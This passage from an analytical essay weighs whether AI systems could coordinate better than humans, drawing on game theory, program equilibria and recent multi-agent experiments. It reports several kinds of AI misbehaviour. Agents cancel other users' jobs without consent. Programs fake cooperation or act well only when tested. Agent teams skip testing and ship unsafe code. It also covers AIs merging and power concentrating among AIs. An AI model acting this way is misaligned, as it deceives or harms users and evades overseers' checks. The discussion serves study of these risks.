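Pope limits the claim to powerful minds of the "near future", and Dai says only that the wider search will happen "sooner or later", so both could be right. The objection would refute Dai's premise only if whatever keeps AI systems close to human minds now continues to do so.

The shortage of workable learning processes may well last. If prediction and reward are simply good ways to learn, future engineers will probably keep using them. But Pope also argues that the learning process determines much less about a mind than the data does. The same transformer design can play chess or write letters, depending on what it is trained on. So the shortage is the part of Pope's argument most likely to last, but it constrains minds less than the data does, and developers have already begun to change the data.

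Developers have reasons to keep using human data. Most AI systems have to work with people, and a model that understands human language, law and manners is easier to sell. Starting with existing text is also much cheaper than letting a model discover everything from nothing. These reasons apply more strongly to an AI that answers customers' letters than to one that deals mainly with other AI systems. If companies hand more of their bargaining to AI agents, they might lose little if those agents negotiate in a style that no person would recognise.

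The objection also requires every important developer to stay near human minds, as Arbital's warning about universal claims suggests, while Dai's argument requires only one successful search to move away from them. That search would still have to find a system better than its human-like rivals, which is far from guaranteed. If this takes decades, the AI systems built in the meantime may matter more than later ones, because they will help write the rules and build their successors.

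## What would let an artificial mind coordinate better, or worse, than a human?

Dai's premise that better coordinators exist depends both on a large space of possible minds and on people finding coordination hard partly because of the kind of minds they have, so that a different kind of mind could find it easier.

### The parts of a coordination problem

Suppose two fishing crews share a lake and the fish are running out. The crews have to find a deal, which means working out how many fish they can safely take. They have to divide the gain, perhaps by splitting a limit of 100 tonnes a year equally or by giving 70 tonnes to the crew with more mouths to feed. They have to enforce the deal, because each crew would profit from fishing secretly at night. They also need common knowledge of all this, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If each crew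 is ready to stop at 50 tonnes but suspects that the other doubts it will stop, both may carry on fishing.

Dai and Hanson disagreed about how much shared values would help agents coordinate. Shared values would remove two of the four difficulties. If both crews cared only about how well the whole village ate, neither would cheat or mind how they divided the catch. But they could still misjudge the number of fish or fail to learn each other's plans.

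In a well-known puzzle, two allied generals will win if they attack on the same morning and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes a time but can't tell whether the message arrived. The other sends a confirmation but can't tell whether that arrived either. Computer scientists have proved that no number of messages gives the generals common knowledge, so Hanson was right that shared aims aren't enough for coordination.

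In practice, generals with plenty of messengers can be almost certain that an order will get through. If the enemy captures one messenger in ten and the first general sends ten with the same order, the chance that none arrives is one in ten billion. Machines can easily repeat a message, and they can send information much faster than people can. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. An ordinary gigabit network link carries about 25 million times as much. An AI system could also send an exact record of what it saw, whereas a person would have to describe it from memory.

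Neither Dai nor Hanson measured the coordination costs they were arguing about. But AI systems would probably have some advantage whichever of them is right, because fast and exact communication reduces several of the costs that remain when values match. It helps less when nobody knows the best plan. For example, a company with perfectly loyal employees in constant contact could still build a product that nobody wanted.

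### Why enforcement matters so much

One reader of Dai's 2019 post thought dividing the gain was the bigger obstacle, citing children fighting over a toy, couples arguing about the dishes, and war. The reader suggested that two countries would never fight if it were common knowledge who would win, since they could skip the war and its losses.

Dai replied with an example in which country A would conquer country B with a probability of 0.9, and the war would cost each side a trillion dollars. Both would gain by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten results. But if A loses the roll, it still has an army with a 90% chance of winning, and nothing stops it from attacking. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B does better to fight. B could instead surrender in return for a payment that makes up for losing its 10% chance of staying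 independent, but once A rules B, it can take the payment back. The two countries therefore can't avoid the war, even though they agree about the odds and could easily agree on a fair division.

Dai also gave a peaceful example. Universities can enforce an agreement to reward published papers, because anyone can count papers. They can't easily enforce an agreement to reward work on the most important problems, so academics put too much of their effort into publishing.

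People have ways of enforcing deals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists several, including repeated dealings, outside rewards and penalties, and linking separate negotiations, as in trade talks at the World Trade Organization. The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects, shows when repetition works. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the traditional payoffs, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

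Now suppose that the players may meet again and that each stops cooperating for good after one betrayal. If there is a 90% chance of another round each time, they can expect ten rounds. An honest player expects 30 points, and a player who cheats at once expects 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. If the chance of another round is below 50%, cheating earns more points. Repetition therefore works well between neighbours and regular customers, but badly for large, one-off decisions such as whether to conquer a country. New ways of enforcing deals would make the most difference for those large decisions.

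### Merging

Merging would solve the enforcement problem because there would be no separate party left to break the deal. Dai's message *trade or merge?* (2008), sent to a mailing list about advanced AI, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information the other lacks. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble with managers who serve themselves at the owners' expense (agency costs).

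Two AI systems could merge without this drawback by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and property. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, because it would have no private aims to pursue afterwards. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying which program an existing AI is running, and suggested that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that couldn't merge might alter themselves to share an aim, with a trusted third party checking that everyone did so. That process might stop when two groups remained, since nobody would be left to act as the third party.

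Suppose a paperclip-making AI and a staple-making AI are choosing between three plans for a site they could run together. The first two columns of numbers give each AI's utility for each plan.

| Plan | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Average | Staple AI, rescaled | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Staples only | 0 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Shared factory | 7 | 7 | 7 | 70 | 38.5 |

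With equal weights, the merged AI builds the shared factory. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, like the choice between centimetres and inches. If the staple AI multiplies all its utilities by ten, it makes the same choices on its own, but the merged AI now makes only staples. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until the two AIs agree on a scale, which amounts to deciding how to divide the gain.

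The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that avoids the problem of scale. It measures each side's gain over what that side would get without a deal, and picks the plan with the highest product of the two gains. If each AI would get 2 on its own, the shared factory gives each a gain of 5 and scores 5 × 5 = 25. Rescaling either side's values can't change which plan wins. But under this rule, each side does better if its own fallback improves or the other's gets worse. An AI that could destroy half of what the other values would get a larger share in the merger, so both have a reason to build weapons before talks begin. They also have a reason to exaggerate how well they would do alone. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this among the unsolved problems of bargaining over a shared AI.

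Critch's main result concerns parties with different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement.

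Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them, and they disagree about what colour it will see first. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do as well for both of them as one that shifts weight towards whoever predicts better. With equal fixed weights, it would always cut the cake in half, since that scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15. Critch proved that if an arrangement can't be improved for one party without making it worse for the other, it must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and give more weight over time to whoever predicts better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and she thought red was nine times as likely as he did, her weight is nine times his after the robot sees red, and 729 times his after three such observations. If they agree about the facts, the weights never change.

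The gain in this example is partly an illusion, because Alice and Bob can't both be right. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each will get 15 on average, less than the value they placed on half a cake. An AI with poor judgement might agree to a merger that looked excellent and soon have almost no say in what its successor did. Critch assumes that Alice and Bob have already heard each other's reasons and still disagree. AI systems that could share all their evidence might have fewer disagreements of this kind.

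Today's AI systems don't have utility functions that anyone could write down. In the 2023 discussion that Paulson started, Dai answered that they could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise, much as parents raise a child together. Noble families once arranged marriages partly to produce such a shared successor. Unlike parents, who can't choose their child's character and usually keep their property until late in life, the AI systems would choose their successor's aims and hand over everything at once.

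Each AI system would still need to be sure that the successor had the agreed aims. Developers can't yet guarantee that for the systems they train, and a merging AI would also face the risk that its partner had hidden something in the design. Developers already combine language models by averaging their parameters, which works mainly for models adapted from the same original. The combined model often has the skills of both, but that doesn't show what its aims are.

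### Copies and correlated choices

Anyone with an AI system's file can run many copies of it at once. The copies share a language, a stock of knowledge and a way of solving problems, so they should find deals more easily than strangers do. But copies with identical aims can still have different interests. Two copies that each want to keep themselves running will compete if there is only enough power for one, whereas two that want as many paperclips as possible in the universe won't mind which of them gets the power.

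Copies of a mind can have the same aim and still want opposite things if the aim refers to whoever holds it. Many aims that people give to AI systems do this in effect. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate for them, both copies have the instruction to get the best price for their client, so one wants a low price and the other a high one. In the 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo imagined billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working on computers around the world, and asked what would happen if they decided that they should be in charge. Paulson expected that most of them would instead end up working for whichever group of people they were closest to.

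Copies of an artificial mind might cooperate even when their interests conflict, because their choices are correlated. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who think alike and are in the same situation will reach the same decision, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. They will either both cooperate or both defect, and both do better if they cooperate, so each should cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this argument back to the 1960s. The opposing argument is that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right.

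Two exact copies of a program that doesn't act at random will give the same answer to the same input. In a prisoner's dilemma, each copy gets 3 if that answer is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect". If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The case for cooperating weakens as the copies become less alike. Suppose that two similar systems make the same choice with a probability of 90%, and that each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. The expected value of cooperating is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and that of defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The two are equal when the probability of a match is five in seven, or about 71%. Copies that represent a buyer and a seller have different clients and memories, so they may match less often than that.

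### Reading each other's code

AI systems that aren't copies might still predict each other by reading each other's programs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the others before it acts. In a program equilibrium, no player can do better by submitting a different program if the others keep theirs.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one switches to any other program, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so they cooperate in a single round, with no court to enforce a deal and no later rounds in which to punish defection. Two programs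 that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

This kind of cooperation breaks easily. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the programs will defect if one of them has even an extra comment in its code, though the computer ignores comments. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, however that program is written. FairBot can't be cheated as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

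Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. A proof of it would make it true, because each FairBot cooperates once it finds such a proof, and this can be proved from their code. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. Both programs find it, and neither has to go first.

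Barasz and colleagues worked with programs that had unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch showed that the result also holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that about 95% of the roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty they asked wrongly guessed that two such programs would defect.

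These proofs need programs that are easy to analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld designed a program that runs the other program instead of reasoning about it. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another, but after about 100 steps on average one program cooperates without simulating, and every program before it in the chain copies that choice. An opponent that always defects would get 5 points 1% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating.

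Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the number can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. They also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's approach allows.

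Tennenholtz's approach, in which programs read each other's code, can enforce almost any division of the gain from cooperation, but it doesn't help the players choose one. He proved that programs can sustain any result the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others can't stop it from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. In one equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other defects half the time, so they average 1.5 and 4 points. Another equilibrium reverses the roles. If each player submits a program that accepts only the equilibrium that player prefers, the programs will end up punishing each other.

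### When the program on show isn't the one that runs

Barasz and colleagues describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as one of the most artificial features of their results. An AI that wanted to cheat could display a cooperative program and run a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but can act in any way, the only stable outcomes, setting aside random choices, are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

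Partial information can still help. Duclaux and colleagues took eight simple programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. More information generally allowed more cooperation, and populations in which successful programs spread also became more cooperative. The exceptions were a few narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. But testing an opponent has limits, because a program that can recognize a test may choose to behave well only then.

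AI systems may find ways to prove which program they are running. Some computer chips can already sign a statement that identifies the software loaded on them. A party relying on that statement has to trust the chip's maker and still has to work out what the software will do. Predicting the software's behavior is the harder part for a neural network, because its parameters are easy to copy but very hard to interpret. Paulson compared AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

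Being readable also has a disadvantage. If a negotiating AI's code includes the lowest price it will accept, a buyer who reads the code will offer that price. The AI could avoid this by committing to refuse any offer below a fair price, but then it has to decide what is fair, and the buyer's AI may have committed to a different price.

### Minds that would coordinate worse than people

Some of the abilities that could make AI systems better at coordination could also make them worse at it. An AI that can make binding promises can also make binding threats and demands, and may hurry to do so before its rival does. Suppose that two AI systems can gain a total of 100 by working together, but each has irrevocably committed to accept no less than 60. They get nothing, while two people who had made the same demands could change their minds and might settle for 50 each.

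Minds that understand each other better can also coordinate worse. Critch and colleagues studied a trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It looks friendlier than a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. But two trusting programs defect against each other, because Löb's theorem lets each prove that the other will defect. By the same reasoning, two suspicious programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when a trusting program meets a suspicious one, the trusting one cooperates and the suspicious one defects. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to real institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to expect betrayal.

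Software is also hard to punish. A government can usually find a person who cheats, because they have one body and one face, but a program might copy itself to another country or return under a new name. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance of meeting the same partner again, and the partner also has to be recognisable. Two people in the same town may easily meet these conditions when two anonymous programs would not. This matters less for the largest AI models, which need data centres that are difficult to hide, and for an AI whose promises others can check in advance.

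People also have a good deal in common, which helps them coordinate. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate, and most of them chose Grand Central Station at noon. Two minds from distant parts of the space of possible minds might share no such obvious answer. Today's AI systems don't have this problem, since they are more likely than people to make the same mistakes as one another. A wider search should produce better coordinators, but it would also make an AI more likely to have to deal with partners very unlike itself, which are harder to coordinate with.

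People cooperate more than narrow self-interest would suggest. A 1995 review by David Sally of several decades of experiments found that people in dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma cooperated a little under half the time. Two FairBots would always cooperate with each other, while two programs that maximised their own scores without reading each other's code or expecting to meet again never would.

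### A larger region of what?

So some possible designs coordinate better than humans and others worse. Dai's premise that better coordinators exist is already true in one narrow sense, because two copies of Oesterheld's program, which is a few lines long, cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma far more reliably than people do. But the program can't do anything else. Dai's argument requires a mind that is capable enough to win a competition and can also make promises that others can verify. Large neural networks are capable, but so far they are difficult to interpret.

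A wider range of possible minds helps coordination only if the minds differ in ways that affect it. Engineers could build minds that know ten times as much as today's models, think in thousands of different styles, and have every kind of robot body, without making any of them better at showing a partner what it will do next week. A method for checking another system's aims would add much less variety but might improve coordination far more.

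Evolution hardly varied some of the features that matter most for coordination. No animal with a brain can show another exactly how it will decide, or pass everything it knows to a successor they designed together. Engineers therefore have a good chance of finding something new without searching very far, which is a better reason than the size of the space of possible minds to think that engineering can reach further than evolution did. This argument is strongest for enforcement and the exchange of information, and weakest for dividing the gains from cooperation, where the parties' interests conflict. Two AI systems that could check each other's promises perfectly would still have to agree on which promises to make.

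## How well do today's AI agents coordinate?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, expects people to gradually improve AI systems' ability to coordinate. Barnett thinks some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans, but that higher intelligence won't automatically make them do so. Barnett also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans.

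Experiments with current AI agents can test part of this forecast. Dai's argument is mainly about agents with different aims. Many copies of one model running under the same instructions can get a lot of work done, but they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to cheat one another.

### Games between models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, play 1,224 games of ten rounds each against one another and themselves. GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by defecting. When a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. But it resumed cooperating when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

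GPT-4 did worse when coordinating meant accepting the lower-scoring option. In one game, two players score only if they choose the same activity, but one gets 10 points for football and 7 for ballet, and the other gets the reverse. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the activity that scored it more, even against a partner that alternated, so the two matched only half the time. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's choice before making its own improved the results.

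Those models date from 2023 or earlier. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The human rate falls between these two. A model's developer was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size or generation was.

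Affonso also found that models with similar average cooperation rates cooperate for different reasons. A player who knows that the game ends after round ten can defect in that round unpunished. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people. An agreement with Gemini 3 Pro would therefore be safe only while it expected further dealings. Affonso tested the strongest models only once per condition. They played against simple fixed programs, so the results don't show how they would treat each other.

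Instructions may matter as much as the model. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that were told to maximise their own points in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In single-round versions, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. That included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's tests. Affonso's prompts gave only the rules, and the games had several rounds, so either difference could explain the change. An agent negotiating for a customer will probably have instructions closer to those in *CoopEval*.

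Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The models proposed and voted on two of these, mediators and contracts. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 3 points and the other player got 0, while mutual cooperation earned each player 2 and mutual defection 1. If a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating.

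| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gain achieved | Share after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round with no agreement | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown | A new partner each round, with a longer record of past play | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with only partners' own games shown | A new partner each round, with a shorter record | 32% | Not measured |
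| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | A third party plays for those who choose to use it | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Players agree payments that depend on their actions | 80% | 100% |

The middle column of percentages comes from an even mix of the six models, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models with higher scores became more common. This selection almost eliminated cooperation when no arrangement supported it, and made it nearly universal under the last three arrangements.

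These results fit the view that enforcement is the main obstacle to coordination. The models could invent and accept useful deals, but the experiment's software carried out every contract. Outside the experiment, agents would need some other way to guarantee payment. The models also used reputation poorly. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

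### Agents that can read each other's strategies

Game theorists have proved that programs can cooperate by reading each other's code, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested how well language models do this. The models read the code of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time when all the names in the code were replaced with random strings. That is impressive, but an error rate of about one in eight would be alarming in an irreversible deal.

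The researchers also had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against each other and revise them after seeing the opponent's last version. Copies told to deceive their opponents scored only slightly better than the copies they faced. In simulated selection on the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their scores displaced both. In these experiments, readable code made cooperation possible but did not ensure it.

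*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all, after reading a short document that describes how the other player would decide in the same position. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and judged what the deciding player's strategy required. Of nine strategies, the best was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last.

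Two of the cooperative strategies took the money from each other, although both were meant to encourage cooperation. One refused to share with players who were generous to the selfish, because such generosity rewards selfishness. The other refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. Glass's game assumes that players follow the documents they show, so even complete honesty about intentions doesn't settle disagreements over what is fair.

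### Copies and mixed groups

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models playing against copies of themselves and against each other. The three larger models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with their own copies and with one another. Every pairing that included the smallest model ended in mutual defection, because it defected and the larger model defected in response. Testing a model only against its own copies can therefore make its coordination look much more reliable than it would be in a mixed population.

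When the same models answered directly in a game like the one about football and ballet, 11 of the 12 pairings mostly or always chose the activity preferred by the player in the first seat, whichever model that was. The other player knew that it would earn more from the alternative. The models probably shared a habit learned from similar data, which let them coordinate without bargaining but favored the player in the first seat.

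Similar agents coordinate worse when they need to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if the right number of them chose a resource called A. Groups of OpenAI's Sol model completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent in a group a different number, and fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine the same number. The total number of agents choosing A barely changed, but those agents were spread more evenly across groups when each group member had a different number. Google's Gemini also did best with different numbers, while Anthropic's Haiku always chose A.

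A model's belief that it faces a copy can also affect its behaviour in odd ways. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game with a shared pot. Each player received 10 points per round and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.8 points to the player who put it in and 1.6 to the pair. In some games they told each model, falsely, that its opponent was the same model.

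If the models reasoned that a copy would choose as they did, being told they were playing with copies should have made them contribute more. But when instructed to put the common good first, all four models contributed less, GPT-4o by about 2.3 points per round. When instructed to be selfish, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed more. Most of these effects shrank or changed direction when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round, so the models showed little sign of a stable policy for dealing with copies.

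### Teams with one owner

Agents that share an owner and a goal avoid most of the conflicts in these games, but they still coordinate less well than one might expect. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues of seven popular systems for running teams of agents found that the teams often did little better than one agent. About 42% of the failures came from poor set-up, such as unclear roles, 37% from misunderstandings between agents, and the rest from careless checking or stopping at the wrong time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that better models alone won't fix all of these problems, since organisations of capable people can also fail badly.

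A team also has to perform well enough to justify the cost of running it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched a team for much less money. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a study of 260 team configurations in which coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps must be done in order. It also cites studies in which teams improved results on standard tests. Dividing work among agents is most likely to be worth the cost when they can do the parts separately.

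In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a goal when every agent is responsible for it. They asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and the budget. The test group of 100 included 28 people with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average cost was $1,445.

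Teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, usually gave less weight to safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But on a task of recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's ability, or its behaviour alone, was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

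The researchers had another model read the transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. In the sepsis task, team members were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, and less likely to try to fix it when they noticed that it was missing sick patients. The single agent's advantage, averaged over the models, was 24 percentage points, but it fell to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and attempted a repair. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained much less of the gap there.

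Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. In the sepsis task, this brought teams up to the level of a single agent. It did the same in the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap.

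This gives some support to Hanson's view that agents with matching values may still coordinate badly. The agents ran on identical models and shared a goal, but each did its own part and the overall result suffered. The failure was also fairly easy to fix, with a remedy familiar to project managers.

### Agents that work for different people

Paliskara and colleagues studied something closer to the coordination that Dai's argument concerns. They gave each user a separate agent, had the agents share a scarce resource, and compared the result with one agent serving everybody. Their 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, appointments at a full clinic, and group bookings and food orders. They tested up to five models in each setting.

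A single agent acting for all users usually did better than separate agents. On the computing-budget task, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message each other and 7% for separate agents that couldn't. As the number of agents rose from 4 to 16, the share that took any action fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so the total score didn't reveal the harm to particular users.

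More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, an agent succeeded if it got an urgent patient seen in time and rebooked whoever lost their slot. Opus 5 agents did this for 81% of urgent patients when they could communicate only through shared notes and the calendar, and for about 70% when they could also send messages. In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The agent that placed the order almost always received the request, but read it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. When failed Opus 5 runs were repeated, 73% succeeded if agents were made to read their messages first, compared with 46% if nothing was changed.

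Small changes to the instructions had large effects too. In the clinic task, three added rules, such as not sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent scored 84.3%, but without the extra rules. In the computing budget task, adding a leader that ranked jobs by their value let groups of four and eight agents beat the single agent.

An agent that takes everyone's requests and balances them does roughly what Dai's merged AI would do, so its success suggests that merging could be worthwhile. But these users had only mild conflicts, and the researchers scored what the whole group achieved. A company would be much less willing to let one agent decide between its interests and a rival's. The experiments show that separate agents often do worse than one agent, but they didn't test whether separate agents do worse than human teams on the same tasks.

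### Thousands of agents on one problem

The largest projects look far more impressive. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Ten thousand people would struggle even to plan the work in that time.

These agents had advantages that rival companies' agents would lack. They worked for one owner towards one result and had no need to compete for credit. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A computer can verify OpenAI's proof step by step, so the result doesn't depend on whether every agent was careful or honest. Google DeepMind's teams for designing quantum programs also had a computer to check their work. Business deals rarely have an equivalent test, because the two sides may disagree about what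 counts as a good result.

The Navier–Stokes project is therefore strong evidence that one owner can direct a huge number of AI agents, which matters for how large companies could become, but weak evidence that agents with conflicting aims could reach and keep agreements.

### Is coordination improving gradually?

The evidence supports Barnett's claim that coordination doesn't improve automatically with intelligence. The performance gap between a team and a single agent wasn't consistently smaller for stronger models, and most of the recent models defected more than the older GPT-4o when told to maximise their own points. Different AIs also have very different dispositions, as Barnett expected.

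The evidence for steady progress is weaker. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in the GPT-4o generation to 1.5% in the GPT-5 generation, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. These figures reflect the models' tendency to cooperate more than their ability to, since a model that can fully analyse a game may still defect. But they show how much a company can change its models' behaviour towards others within a few releases, perhaps without intending to.

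Much of the improvement in the team experiments came from changing how the agents were organized rather than changing the model. Adding three rules or a designated leader could quickly turn a poor group into a good one. If someone found a reliable way for AI systems to verify each other's promises, many existing agents might start using it within weeks. Coordination could then improve in jumps, even if the models improved smoothly.

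Barnett argues that if coordination improves slowly, power will also concentrate slowly among AIs, and people will see problems early enough to pull back. One critic replied that gradual growth could still end with advanced AIs acting as a single agent. Barnett answered that gradual growth would at least be predictable, which would make the problem much easier to handle. This argument depends on somebody measuring coordination as it grows, testing mixed groups of agents with conflicting aims and comparing the results with those of people doing the same tasks. Most current tests use either simple games or teams that share a goal, so a large improvement in how rival agents make deals could go unnoticed for some time.

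## Would competition favour minds that coordinate well?

Better coordinators won't become common just because engineers can build them, so Dai's argument also needs competition to favour them. A commenter in the 2019 thread agreed that a wider search makes cooperative minds easier to find, but doubted that competition would favour them. Natural selection acts on genes, and a gene that lets an animal enjoy the benefits of cooperation without giving anything up can spread at the expense of the animals that do cooperate. Biologists call animals with such a gene cheats, and economists would call them free riders.

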